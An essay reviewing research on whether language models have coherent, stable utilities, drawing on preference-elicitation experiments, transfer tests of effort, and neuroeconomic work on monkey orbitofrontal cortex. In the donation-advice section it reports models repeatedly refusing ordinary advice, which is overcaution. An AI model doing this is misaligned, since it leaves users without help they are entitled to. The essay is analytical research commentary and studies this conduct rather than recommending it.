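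The researchers also tested whether the models' choices fitted expected utility. They fitted a utility to each gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as if it were another outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's possible results. The two were closer in more capable models, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. This is stronger evidence than a lack of cycles, because a model could rank every outcome consistently and still value gambles in some other way.

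It is less clear that the models' preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues take greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that has to answer A or B has no way to indicate that it lacks a preference. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was labelled A. It consistently chose the money when the researchers raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that GPT-4o answers A when it is indifferent.

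These answers would also fit a gap in GPT-4o's preferences, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If it still answered A with the options in either order at $3,001 and $3,500, that would suggest a gap rather than indifference.

The researchers' other evidence for indifference is that averaging the answers from both orders makes the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. But averaging would also help if models had a habit of answering A, since no utility for the outcomes can account for it.

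### Making models do what they choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 20 models chose between tasks and then started on the one they chose. By contrast, a model that says it would prefer a kayak never receives one.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures to Celsius. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms.

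Another experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 invented ones. To get the invented questions, the researchers let models write essays on any topic, then had a language model write questions that would prompt similar essays. They called these "leisure" questions. The last experiment used 180 work assignments from nine industries.

For the same length of output, models were generally more likely to choose the short version of a tedious task than of a creative one. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't reason first. The second correlation could more easily be due to chance.

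Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all others. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments.

Wang and colleagues measured coherence by the share of triples that formed a cycle. They measured the strength of a model's preferences by how far its fitted choice probabilities were from 50% on average:

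S = average of |P(i over j) − 0.5|.

For the horse, kayak and parrot, S is 0.28 with the original utilities and 0.42 with the gaps between them doubled. Doubling the gaps therefore both strengthens preferences and reduces cycles. In the Quora experiment, more capable models had stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51) and fewer cycles (−0.67), but these two correlations may partly be the same finding.

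Some models' choices depended heavily on which option came first. In the work experiment, the odds were 257 to 1 in favour of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B choosing the first of two equally attractive tasks. Many of the more capable models had only a small bias.

This affects the evidence that coherence increases with capability, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices. When they excluded the most biased models, the correlation for Quora questions fell slightly, to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models. For the work assignments, it was only −0.25 across 13 models, too weak to distinguish from chance.

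The researchers prefer the results for all 20 models because, they argue, a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is right if we only want to know whether a model satisfies the axioms, but the cause matters if we want to explain its choices. If a model nearly always picks the first option, we can predict its choices without knowing anything about its utilities. A model that loses this habit hasn't necessarily acquired better-organised preferences.

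Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences. Developers want models that will do tedious work for their customers, so they have no obvious reason to train models to avoid it. The aversion is therefore probably unintended, but training could still have caused it. People often write that sorting lists is dull and that inventing metaphors is fun, and a model that learns from their writing might pick up the same attitudes. Researchers could test this by running the experiment on models trained to predict text but not yet trained as assistants, but Wang and colleagues didn't have access to any.

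The preference for leisure questions is also hard to interpret, because a language model wrote those questions and people wrote the others. The researchers told the model to imitate the casual style of real Quora users, but the models being tested may still have responded to some difference in the writing rather than the topic.

Having to do the task makes the choice less hypothetical. Economists use similar designs with people, who have a reason to choose honestly if they will get what they choose. But this reason applies to a language model only if it matters to the model which task it does, and an experiment on whether the model has preferences can't assume that.

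### Changing the wording

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages about software.

Other experiments have found more sensitivity to wording. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, first names and fictional cities, using 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" The models had some clear tendencies, such as choosing the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time and preferring names that were popular for babies born in 2020 to those popular in 1960. But small changes in wording could strengthen or remove a tendency, usually for no reason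 the researchers could see.

The choice of subject probably explains part of this contrast. Hardly anything depends on whether a model picks 412 or 873, and an agent that is indifferent between two options can choose either one, depending on the wording, without violating any axiom. But wording can also affect models' choices when the options clearly differ. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options. A different framing changed the share of long-term choices by more than 20 percentage points in some models and hardly at all in others.

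### Several rankings in one model

Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking plus random noise. If it chooses a horse over a kayak 73% of the time, and the kayak over a parrot 73% of the time, it should choose the horse over the parrot at least 73% of the time, because those two are further apart in the ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether seven models with public weights follow this rule.

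The models answered four kinds of question: which joke is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. Nearly all the models broke the rule on every kind of question, too often for noise around a single ranking to explain it. This was still true when the researchers compared only answers to questions with the same wording and option order.

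Their test assumes that every item has the same kind of noise. The random-utility model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it could fit some of these violations. But neither statistical model can fit a cycle in what a language model usually chooses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

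Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several rankings and use one each time it answers. Its combined choices could then form a cycle, like the votes of the committee that ranked a park, a library and a swimming pool. The researchers fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers and tested them on held-out pairs. Several rankings usually predicted the held-out choices at least as well as one did, and the improvement was greatest for half-lives and the car dilemmas.

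For questions of fact, the extra rankings seem to capture confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among 50 American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues don't claim that the model contains separate rankings, and they note that noise affecting several comparisons at once could produce similar results.

One ranking was enough for some models. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes. An earlier, smaller Gemma model needed about two for the dilemmas and one for jokes. A newer model can therefore be more coherent than an earlier one on one subject and less coherent on another.

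### Fitting costs to medical decisions

Choices between outcomes are weak evidence of how a model acts when it doesn't know what will happen. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

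The same decisions can fit different combinations of beliefs and utilities, as with Nadia's bets on the rain, so the researchers asked each model separately how likely the patient was to be ill. They then estimated how bad a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would have to be for the model's decisions to make sense.

Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the patient has a 20% chance of being ill, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 5% it should rule the illness out, and at 70% it should diagnose it.

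The fitted costs and stated probabilities matched 61% of decisions for Llama 4 Scout, 73% for DeepSeek-R1, and 75% and 82% for two versions of GPT-5. This suggests moderate coherence, but the figures may overstate it because Yamin and colleagues calculated them from the same decisions they had used to estimate the costs. Some models also deferred almost every time in some of the tests, and a model that always defers is easy to fit by assigning deferral a low cost.

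The models' descriptions of their own priorities were poor. Predictions based on the costs in those descriptions matched only 24% to 58% of the models' decisions.

The researchers then added the model's own probability estimate to the question. Although this gave the model no new evidence about the patient, the model became more willing to decide, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. Its decisions also became more consistent, and one version of GPT-5 now always made the choice implied by its newly fitted penalties.

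The researchers also gave the models more accurate probabilities. If the fitted costs described stable preferences, this should have changed only the models' beliefs, and the original costs could have been used to predict how much the decisions would improve. But larger predicted improvements tended to go with slightly smaller real ones, so the original costs fail the what-if test for this change. The predictions were better when the researchers told the models which costs to use. Predicted and real improvements then had a correlation of 0.56, although the models often followed the instruction only in part.

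### Incoherence as random error

Some researchers use "incoherence" for something other than violating an axiom. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is random. They divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

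Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1. The second model is more incoherent in this sense, even though its total error is smaller.

Error-incoherence has little to do with transitivity. An agent with cyclic preferences has no variance in its answers if it always makes the same choices, and an agent that is indifferent between tea and coffee can choose at random without violating any axiom. Error-incoherence also requires a correct answer to compare choices against, which the axioms don't.

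Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had more random errors than shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

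Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Greater randomness on the hardest questions is compatible with the finding that larger models produce fewer cycles, because a model can give consistent one-letter answers about kayaks and horses and still do something different each time it attempts a long programming task.

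Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for tasks like those they tested, where they think the training objectives were close to what people wanted. They acknowledge that even a very capable model could fail mainly through bias if developers reward the wrong thing.

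### What could produce a coherent ranking

Fitted utilities can predict choices accurately within one kind of question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), they correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices but didn't predict how well the models wrote. This accuracy shows that a model's answers follow a ranking, but several kinds of mechanism could produce one.

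The model might assign each outcome a value and choose the one with the higher value, like the program that stored numbers for tea, coffee and water. Or it might have learned a simple pattern, such as always picking the larger number. In that second case, we could predict all its choices between numbers, but we would learn nothing about what it would do if it had to work for what it picked.

A third possibility is that the model has learned which things people describe as good or bad. Writers almost always treat asteroid strikes as disasters and falling poverty as welcome. A model could use this to rank hundreds of outcomes without being disposed to bring any of them about. This would help explain why Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, a similarity they attribute mainly to overlapping training data. The ranking would have to depend on more than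 particular words, since it stayed much the same in other languages.

Chawla and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B which city has more people, and a single ranking fits its answers. We could call the fitted numbers utilities, but they describe what the model believes about populations, so the procedure can also measure things other than preferences.

A language model can also answer consistently on someone else's behalf. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The rankings came from what the model had learned about these people. When nobody asks it to play a part, its answers may likewise describe the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. Utilities fitted to those answers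 could still predict its behaviour while it acts as that assistant, but they might change if someone gave it another role.

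## Experiments on whether fitted utilities predict behaviour elsewhere

We would expect utilities fitted to some of a language model's choices to predict its held-out choices if the model tends to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, but also if it has only learned which outcomes people call good. Predicting held-out choices therefore doesn't show why the model's answers follow a single ranking.

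A transfer test can distinguish the hypothesis that fitted utilities explain a model's choices from the hypothesis that they only redescribe them, because the two make different predictions about what the model will do when it isn't asked to choose. Hempel argued that "rational" has content because a disposition can show itself in many ways, and a transfer test checks whether the disposition behind a model's choices also shows in its other behaviour. If utilities fitted to a model's questionnaire answers also predict how hard it works, they do more than redescribe those answers.

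To predict effort, we have to assume something about the model's beliefs and how much utility it loses by making an effort. Suppose extra care would raise a model's chance of winning an essay competition from 50% to 60%, but the effort would reduce its utility by 0.2. If the prize has a utility of 3, the care adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the expected utility from the prize, so the model should take it. If the prize has a utility of 1, the care adds only 0.1, so the model shouldn't. The prediction can fail because the utilities are wrong, because the model doesn't expect anyone to award the prize, or because it doesn't think care will help.

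### Promising a preferred outcome for good work

Zhou and Ackerman ran a test of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes involved saving different numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, country or species. In the fourth, the outcomes were political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. They were also sensible in that saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility.

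The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese to English. They told each model that judges would compare its work with other entries, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each comparison used two versions of the same task. In one, the funded outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third of the same domain.

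Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They read the pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which they did in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. Among the 3,865 with a winner, work done for the preferred outcome won about half:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
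| Urging the model to try hard against no urging | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome, but these tests could have missed a modest one. A typical combination had about 140 comparisons with a winner, and after correcting for the number of combinations, the preferred side would have had to win about 64% of them for the advantage to count as reliable. The overall interval is more informative. It is consistent with a small effect, but not with one as large as the effect of calling the model "world-class".

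### What the controls rule out

The second row of the table shows that the preferred outcome made no difference even though the models could write better and the judges could tell. Here, the sponsor always promised to fund healthcare at a children's hospital, and the researchers added a passage to one version urging the model to take as much care as it could. This improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Work done for preferred outcomes was no better than work from the hospital version without the urging, winning 48.6% of comparisons.

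Urging the models improved their work for the children's hospital, so they hadn't already been doing their best for it. This also answers a defence of the utilities that the essay competition example suggests. On that defence, a model with no reason to limit its effort should do its best for any outcome it values at all, including the hospital, so we would expect no difference between a good prize and a better one.

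Urging may work as an instruction about what to write, though, rather than as motivation. It made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. The comparison between "world-class" and "skilled" writers helps here because neither version mentions effort. In it, the judges detected the effect of a much subtler cue, although most of that effect came from the essays.

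The models might also have ignored what the sponsor would fund. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman promised funding for causes that the models had probably learned to avoid in training, such as bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. They removed outright refusals and compared the remaining work with entries written for a competition with no sponsor. The work for harmful causes was worse, so the promised outcome could affect the writing. But a model could learn to hold back when it reads about bioweapons without weighing up outcomes in general.

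If the fitted utilities motivated the models, work for the preferred outcome should also have won more often when the difference in utility was larger. The researchers found no reliable trend, although the 10% of comparisons with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%. In *do llms have desires*, his post about the experiment, Ackerman attributes that higher rate to the political policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low, but no better than usual for policies they ranked high. A strong aversion may therefore affect their work even though an ordinary preference doesn't.

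The researchers also let the models reason before writing their essays, which made no difference. Preferred outcomes brought no advantage on mathematics and programming tests, but this result adds little evidence. According to Ackerman's post, even a strong appeal for effort hadn't improved scores on such tests, so the models were probably already performing as well as they could.

### Advice, refusals and performance

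Preferences do predict some other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five models to choose between pairs of entities from a set of 72 that someone might donate to. In separate conversations, they then asked the models which of two entities a user should give money to. Each model's advice closely matched its preferences, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

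This is transfer between two similar questions, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" A model that had merely learned which organisations people admire would answer both in the same way. The researchers had also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

The refusals are more interesting because a refusal isn't a choice between two entities. Models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models needed more attempts for entities they liked less, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused, they nearly always said that donating was a personal decision if they were asked about the entities they liked most, but more often said that they had to stay neutral if asked about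 the ones they liked least. Preferences may not be the cause, however. Controversy about an organisation could both lower its place in a model's ranking and make the model reluctant to discuss it.

Slama and colleagues next asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a given entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred. In the clearer case, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model showed some sign of the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no reliable relationship.

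Preferences also made no detectable difference to how well the models did on longer tasks, in which they used a computer to look up information or solve hacking exercises. The researchers could test only ten entities per model on these tasks, so they could have missed a small effect. As with the mathematics tests, the models may also have had little room to do better by trying harder.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the link between preference and effort that these experiments lack. Five models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks, giving high ratings to explaining code and low ones to counting to a billion. When they later had to pick one of two tasks and do it, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model, at 0.33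 to 0.41.

But the ratings compare different tasks, and a model may give higher ratings to tasks it can do well. Counting to a billion in a chat window, for example, is impossible regardless of motivation. Ackerman similarly suggests in the comments on his post that a model's rating may partly be a prediction of its own performance. His experiment with Zhou avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

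In one experiment, Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and added a sentence about motivation to the instructions. Offering the model $1,000 made it report more motivation and choose the task more often, but such encouragement didn't consistently improve the work. Telling the model that the task was futile or meaningless did make the work worse. The futility message included the advice that there was no point in trying hard, so the model may just have followed that advice.

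### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that language models endorse with the actions they choose. It covered 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic like health or religion. For every value and setting, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, for a total of 14,784 actions. One action expressing social power, for example, was to decide which doctor the family would see and make sure everyone obeyed. The models being tested rated their agreement with each value and separately chose between the two actions.

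On the researchers' main measure, where 1 means perfect agreement between values and actions, GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest at 0.18. These scores make the gap between values and actions look larger than it is, because the measure leaves out every case in which a model both endorsed a value and chose the action that expressed it. GPT-4o-mini's values and actions conflicted in only 15% of cases. The models chose only written descriptions of actions, so the experiment compares two sets of questionnaire answers. It shows that a model's answer about a value in general is an imperfect guide to its answer about a particular case.

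Games come closer to testing behaviour, because a player's choices have consequences within the game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models 15 economic tests, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. Ten of the tests were established, and the researchers designed the other five. The models also played three games with a scripted partner. In one, players paid into a fund that benefited both. In another, they paid to prevent a shared loss, and in the third, they drew on a common resource that could run out.

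The researchers described both the tests and the games with the same utility function. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's and E is the benefit to the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of its concern for money that goes to its partner.

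Suppose that for each token a player pays into the fund, the player gets 0.5 back, a net loss of 0.5, and the partner gets 0.8. If a is 0.5 and only money matters, paying in a token changes the player's utility by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15, so the player should pay. If a is 0, the change is −0.5, so the player should keep the token.

In the economic tests, all three models gave their partner's payoff about the same weight as their own, so a was close to 0.5, but in every game a was close to 0. Utilities fitted to the tests consistently underestimated how much money the models would earn for themselves. This was true even in the last round, when there were no future rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

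Utilities fitted in one game did help to predict choices in another. For this comparison, the researchers told the models what to care about. Predictions using utilities from another game usually matched the models' choices at least as well as predictions that assumed the models followed those instructions perfectly. The shared instructions alone would produce some similarity between the games. But the models had the same instructions in the economic tests too, and those tests were generally a worse guide to how much weight the models gave to money and the environment in the games.

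The fitted utilities changed considerably even between games. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the fitted environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but 0.42 in the game about a common resource. Perhaps the models treat a request to divide money as a question about fairness and a game as something to win. If so, predicting what a model will do requires knowing how it will classify the situation as well as its utilities.

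### Beliefs and utilities together

The medical experiment by Yamin and colleagues tests beliefs and utilities together. A model's stated probabilities and fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of its decisions about whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. The stated probabilities might not be what the model acts on, so the researchers added random errors to them to check how much this could matter. Errors of about 10% changed the typical fitted costs by at most 2.5%, so small random errors wouldn't explain the remaining decisions, though a systematic difference between the probabilities a model reports and those it acts on still might.

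We also saw that the original costs helped to predict how much the models' decisions would improve when the researchers told them which costs to use, but not when the researchers gave them accurate probabilities. The researchers then repeated the calculation with costs fitted to the new decisions, which brought the predicted and real improvements much closer together:

| Change | Correlation using the original description | Correlation after refitting the costs |
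|---|---|---|
| Telling the model which costs to use | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Giving the model accurate probabilities | −0.26 | 0.75 |

Only the first column contains predictions that could have been made in advance, from the model's earlier decisions and the change itself. The second column uses costs refitted to the same decisions whose improvement they are supposed to explain. Yamin and colleagues take the higher figures as support for describing the models in terms of beliefs and costs. These figures do show that such a description still fits after the change, and that accurate probabilities altered the models' apparent costs as well as their information. But if we have to refit the description after each change, it comes close to only redescribing the models' choices.

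### Why preferred outcomes didn't improve the work

The result of the writing experiment has at least three possible explanations. The utilities may be artefacts of asking models to choose between outcomes. They may reflect real preferences that don't govern effort. Or the models may not have believed that a sponsor would fund anything.

The utilities don't depend on one form of question. When Slama and colleagues asked models to rank 36 entities in a single list, the ranking correlated at 0.91 or higher with the one from paired choices. But both methods elicit opinions. The utilities could be stable opinions about which outcomes are better, without any tendency to bring those outcomes about. That would explain why they predict advice so well and effort so badly.

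On the second reading, training has made the models work equally well for everyone, just as a good nurse may like some patients more than others and still treat them all with the same care. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have this effect. This would fit the finding by Wang and colleagues that models have strong preferences about which tasks to do. Wang and colleagues also let models write about anything they liked, and 84% of the essays were contemplative, which fits the models' preference for answering questions that invite such writing. The models didn't always choose contemplative activities in their free time. When the researchers gave them a computer, Claude Opus 4.6 made mathematical pictures and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

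It would help to know how people behave in the same experiment, but Zhou and Ackerman didn't test any. Someone who writes grant proposals for a living might not write better ones for a favourite charity either, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no preferences between charities.

A reader of Ackerman's post raised the third possibility, that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful causes affected the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that doubt rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. The first point is the weaker evidence against this possibility, because a model might avoid helping with a bioweapons project whether or not it believes the project exists. The second is some evidence against it, although models don't always write down what influences them.

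To tell the three readings apart, researchers could use prizes they can deliver. They could fit a model's utilities for tasks, then promise it a task it prefers, such as writing an essay instead of sorting words, if its next report is good enough. In one version, they would keep this promise many times within the same session, so that the model had evidence that they keep it. In another, they would only make the promise. Separately, they could put both tasks in a computer workspace, make the preferred one take more steps to reach, and, without asking the model to choose, see which one it opens.

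| If the utilities are | Takes extra steps to reach the preferred task | Works better for a prize it has seen delivered | Works better for a prize it has only been promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions given when asked | No | No | No |
| Preferences that don't govern effort | Yes | No | No |
| Preferences that do, but the model doubts the promise | Yes | Yes | No |

The researchers would also have to give some models their preferred tasks regardless of how well those models worked. Otherwise, a model's reports might improve just because it had been doing more of the tasks it prefers.

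## Evidence from inside brains and models

Researchers can also look for utilities directly, by recording what happens inside an agent while it chooses. To count as a utility in the mechanism that produces the agent's choices, an internal quantity must meet three conditions. It must track the utilities fitted to those choices. The agent must compare the quantity's level for one option with its level for another. And changing the quantity must change the agent's choices as the fitted utilities predict.

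A correlation meets only the first condition. Suppose the program that stores three separate rules about tea, coffee and water also writes 3, 2 or 1 to a log whenever it encounters one of the drinks. The logged numbers would match the fitted utilities perfectly, but changing them wouldn't affect what the program picks, because it never reads the log.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

Neuroeconomists looked for utilities in brains long before anyone looked for them in language models. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of different juices. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where the work continued, the researchers inferred the relative value of the juices from the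 monkeys' choices and then used it to interpret the neurons' activity. For example, if a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it.

When a monkey chooses between juices, three groups of its brain cells track different parts of the choice. Each offer value cell tracks the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey picks, and chosen juice cells track which juice that is. The last two groups could only be reflecting a decision the monkey has already made. Offer value cells are better candidates for utilities because they could supply the input to the decision.

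In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) then checked whether these signals depend on the menu, and found neurons whose response to a juice stayed the same when the alternative changed. Harvard's *transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to a diner whose neurons respond the same way to steak whether the other dish is salmon or lobster.

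If a monkey's brain gives each juice a value that doesn't depend on which other juice is offered, and the monkey takes the juice with the higher value, its choices can't form a cycle. This would explain why its preferences are transitive, whereas a representation theorem assumes that they are. If the value of grape juice went up whenever the alternative was apple, the monkey could have cyclic preferences.

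A cell's firing rate isn't a utility, though. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how offer value cells adjust to the range of amounts on offer. Suppose a cell fires up to 20 extra spikes per second when the monkey is offered between 0 and 5 drops of grape juice, which is 4 for each drop. If the experimenter starts offering up to 10 drops, the cell adjusts to 2 for each drop. If the monkey compared this rate directly with that of an apple juice cell whose range hadn't changed, grape juice would seem half as valuable as before. But the monkeys' preferences didn't change with the range, so something later in the decision process must correct for the cells' adjustment.

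### Changing the signal

To test the third condition, researchers passed small electric currents through the same area in monkeys that saw two offers one after the other. Currents of 25 microamps or more during one of the offers biased the monkeys' choices, and the bias depended on the range of amounts on offer. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) summarises this earlier experiment.

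We would expect this result if the current makes offer value cells fire more, because four extra spikes per second correspond to one drop of grape juice when the range is 0 to 5 drops, but to two drops when it is 0 to 10. The result would be hard to explain if the cells were like the program's log.

Ballesta and colleagues then used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamps, to test the second condition. They described each monkey's choices with a formula that, if we leave out the order of the offers, is

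P(apple) = Φ(η × log(apple drops / (ρ × grape drops))),

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the random-utility model, ρ is the value of grape juice relative to apple, and η measures how reliably the monkey chooses the more valuable offer. Suppose ρ is 3 and the monkey can have four drops of apple or one of grape. If η is 2, it takes the apple 72% of the time. If η falls to 1, it does so only 61% of the time, although it is still indifferent at exactly three drops.

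The weak current had this second kind of effect. Applied during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, the current reduced η without noticeably changing ρ. Applied during the first offer, it didn't reduce η. The monkeys didn't make more errors in the task, respond more slowly or fall back on habits such as choosing one side, so they probably hadn't just lost interest. The researchers conclude that neurons in this area help to compare values. This is good evidence for the second condition, although it comes from only two monkeys. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) also reports that many neurons there track the difference in value between two options once the second one appears.

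Results from rodents are less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that switching off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats did not change their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. Switching off the middle part did disrupt another task in the same rats, which showed that the method worked. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off the outer part in mice made their choices erratic. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both a lower outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a deeper region, the striatum, to make such decisions.

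Kuwabara and colleagues found the same three groups of cells in mice as in monkeys, but the mouse cells represented where an offer was instead of which juice it was. The mechanism may therefore differ between species or tasks, and this is a small case of multiple realisation. The difference matters for prediction because a mechanism tied to places might respond differently if someone moved the juices during a choice.

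If we know the mechanism, we can also say what happens when it stops working. When researchers switched off the area in mice, the animals tended to repeat their previous choice or keep licking on one side. Nobody could have predicted that from the utilities fitted to their earlier choices.

### "As if" and "because"

The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher distinguishes "as if" theories of choice, like that of Friedman and Savage, from "because" theories. According to a "because" theory, monkeys choose as they do because their brains compare something that plays the role of utility. Brain recordings and stimulation can refute this kind of theory, but they can't refute an "as if" theory, since it is not about brains.

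Gul and Pesendorfer's argument for economics without psychology suggests the reply that economists don't need "because" theories. Someone who wants to know how a tax will affect sales of grape juice can study what people buy at different prices, and will learn little more from recording their brain activity. The forecast could be right even if every shopper's brain worked differently.

This is a good defence of how economists work, but it doesn't turn an "as if" theory into an explanation of a particular choice. It also applies best to conditions like those where economists have already observed people's choices. To predict the effects of a brain injury, or of an electrical current applied during the second offer, we need to know about the mechanism.

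### Probes and steering in language models

Recording from a language model is much easier than recording from a monkey because researchers with access to the model can read every number it computes. Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to look for utilities in these numbers. A probe multiplies each number in one layer of the model by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights so that the total for each outcome, such as receiving a kayak, would match the utility implied by the model's choices. In larger models, utilities from the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices directly.

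Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models contain representations of utility, and compare this with findings in animals. But their probe reads a model's activity without changing it, so the result meets the first condition and is comparable to the 2006 recordings, not the later stimulation. Like the fitted utilities, the probe's values may only reflect how people usually rate each outcome.

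"Utility Engineering" also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, whose members had profiles based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias even in scenarios that weren't part of its training, so the change was more general than a list of corrected answers. The result doesn't show whether the training altered the quantity that the probes detect or some other part of the model.

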